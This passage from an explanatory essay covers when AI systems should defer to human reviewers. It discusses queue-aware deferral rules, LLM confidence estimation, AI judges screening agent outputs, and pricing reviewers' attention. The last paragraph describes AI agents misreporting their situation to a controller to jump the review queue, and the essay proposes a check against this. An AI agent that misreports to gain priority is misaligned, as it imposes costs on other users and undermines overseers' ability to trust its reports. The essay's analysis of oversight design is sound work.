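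Deferring a case to a human creates the same externality. Lykouris and Weng point out that social media platforms typically send a post to human reviewers when its estimated harm falls between two fixed limits. But the limits stay the same when reviewers are overloaded, and a post's average harm doesn't show how much a review would help.

Suppose one post is equally likely to do $1 of harm or $1 of good. Its average harm is zero, which puts it on the borderline between being kept and being removed, and reviewing it would avoid an expected loss of $0.50. Another post has a 30% chance of doing $10 of harm and a 70% chance of doing $2 of good. Its average harm is $1.60, so without review the software would remove it, at an expected loss of 0.7 × $2 = $1.40. Reviewing the second post is worth almost three times as much, even though it is further from the borderline.

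Lykouris and Weng's rule multiplies the loss that a review would avoid by a fixed weight, and sends the post to review if the result exceeds the number of posts of the same type already waiting. With a weight of 10, the first post would go to review only if fewer than five posts of its type were waiting, and the second only if fewer than 14 were.

Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, apply the idea to a language model that answers questions and can pass them to a queue of experts. The system defers a question if

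chance that the model is wrong × cost of an error > cost of a review + cost of the extra waiting

In their experiments, the penalty is 1 for an error, 0.25 for a review, and 0.03 per round for each queued question. The experts have a 35% chance of finishing a question each round. Even with an empty queue, deferring a question carries an expected penalty of at least 0.31, so the system should keep any answer that is at least 69% likely to be right. As the queue grows, it should also keep less reliable answers.

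Like the moderation software described earlier, the system has to learn how reliable the model is solely from the cases that people review, and after a delay. If a few lucky answers make the model look reliable, the system may stop deferring similar questions and never get the reviews that would correct its estimate. Saketos and colleagues' method, KL-PBD, therefore uses a deliberately low estimate of the model's accuracy. In a run of 100,000 questions, it would estimate the accuracy at 50% after 20 correct answers out of 20, and at 87% after 100 out of 100.

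Saketos and colleagues measured the model's confidence by having it answer each question 20 times and counting how many answers agreed. Agreement was a poor guide to accuracy on MedMCQA, a set of medical exam questions. Even when all 20 answers agreed, the larger of two small Qwen models was right 79% of the time and the smaller one 68%. They also measured each method's extra cost compared with a system that knew the model's true accuracy. Treating the share of agreeing answers as the chance of being right produced 20 to 65 times as much extra cost as a less cautious variant of KL-PBD.

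Both methods in that comparison took the queue into account, so it shows the danger of trusting a model's confidence, not of ignoring the queue. In separate tests, methods that ignored the queue generally did much worse when reviews took time. When experts answered every question before the next one arrived, taking the queue into account gave no advantage.

### Automating more when the queue is long

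*Operating Imperfect AI* proves that the risk threshold above which software should send a case to a human rises with the length of the queue, if the cost of congestion grows at least in proportion to that length. The paper also considers software that becomes less reliable, for instance because it meets unfamiliar cases. More cases then deserve review, which is a reason to lower the threshold. But reviewers can also expect more work, which makes their time more valuable and is a reason to raise it. The threshold should fall if the cost of errors increases enough to outweigh the rise in the value of reviewers' time.

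No adjustment helps if safety requires more reviews than people can do. Suppose the running example's agents propose 100 actions an hour, of which 30% need a review when the agents work normally and 80% when they malfunction. The five responders can do 50 reviews an hour. If the agents malfunction a fifth of the time, they need an average of 0.8 × 30 + 0.2 × 80 = 40 reviews an hour, which the responders can manage. If they malfunction half the time, the average rises to 55, and the only options are to add responders, limit the agents' actions or skip necessary reviews.

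The main danger of tying the risk level for approvals to queue length is that an agent may delete records in a busy hour that a person would have checked in a quiet one. High-stakes actions should therefore stay on hold however long the queue is.

Montanari, Scarsini and Perchet (2026), in *Learning When to Automate*, use the queue to decide when a customer-service chatbot should try a task before a human does. The chatbot tries tasks of a given type once

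number waiting × chance of success × cost of an unfinished task ≥ V

where V sets how much queueing the company accepts in order to save on the chatbot. The software learns the success rates and the human's speed as it goes. For 10,000 tasks, the value of V used in their proof is 100. In one of their simulated types, the chatbot succeeds 82% of the time and an unfinished task costs 2.3, so it would start once 54 tasks were waiting. That is a long queue for blocked agents. Montanari and colleagues count the cost of using the chatbot and of tasks left over at the end, but not of the time tasks spend waiting, so a help desk would have to add that cost before using the rule.

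An AI "judge" can also check agents' work before people review it. Lin and Zhang (2026), in *When to Screen, When to Bypass*, show that the right amount of checking depends on whether the agents, the judge or the people are in shortest supply. They set that amount according to long-run capacity, not the current length of the queue.

Suppose agents can produce 100 outputs an hour, of which 30% are wrong. A judge can check 60 of these an hour, but it rejects 20% of the correct ones and accepts 10% of the wrong ones. Agents have to redo whatever the judge or a human rejects. If people can review 50 outputs an hour, using the judge at full capacity raises the number of correct outputs they approve an hour from 35 to about 44. If people can review 90, it lowers the number from 63 to about 62, because agents spend too much time redoing correct work. In that case, people approve the most correct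 outputs, about 67 an hour, when the judge checks only about 24.

### What happens when the assumptions fail

Wang and colleagues' policy needs estimates of how often searches succeed and how often the human is available. In tests with wrong estimates, its average cost rose from 0.10% above the optimum to at most 0.74% above, although the worst case was 10.3% above. It did worst when the estimate of the human's availability was too low. In that test the version without prices did better, at 0.53%, so a pool that can't estimate its responders' availability may gain nothing from pricing their attention.

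The model also leaves out some common situations. It assumes that no new tasks arrive, that agents can't act on a guess and correct it later, and that the human's availability in one period is independent of their availability in the next. In practice, someone who has just sat down to answer questions will probably answer several.

Nearly all these models assume that human answers are correct, which makes deferral look better than it is. With the penalties Saketos and colleagues use, deferring a question that the AI model has a 60% chance of getting right avoids an expected loss of 0.40, which exceeds the minimum deferral penalty of 0.31. If the expert is right only 85% of the time, deferring avoids a loss of only 0.25, so the system should keep the AI model's answer. The case for deferring is weaker still when the queue is long, since tired reviewers may give worse answers as well as later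 ones.

A central controller has to track what every agent is doing, which is difficult when the agents come from different companies. A pool could instead publish a price per question and let each agent decide whether to ask. If a minute of waiting costs $1, the running example implies a price of about $23 in the normal hour. In a sustained busy hour, the price would start at about $720 but fall as agents stopped asking, so the pool would have to update it constantly, like the price of an urgent mark.

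Both approaches fail if agents misreport their situation. In the three-task example, A's agent could falsely claim that its records don't contain the answer. The controller would then answer A first instead of B, which lowers A's expected cost from 5.04 to 4.10 but raises the combined expected cost for B and C by 1.23. This has the same effect as exaggerating urgency. The controller could guard against it by comparing each agent's claims with the success rate of past searches for similar facts.
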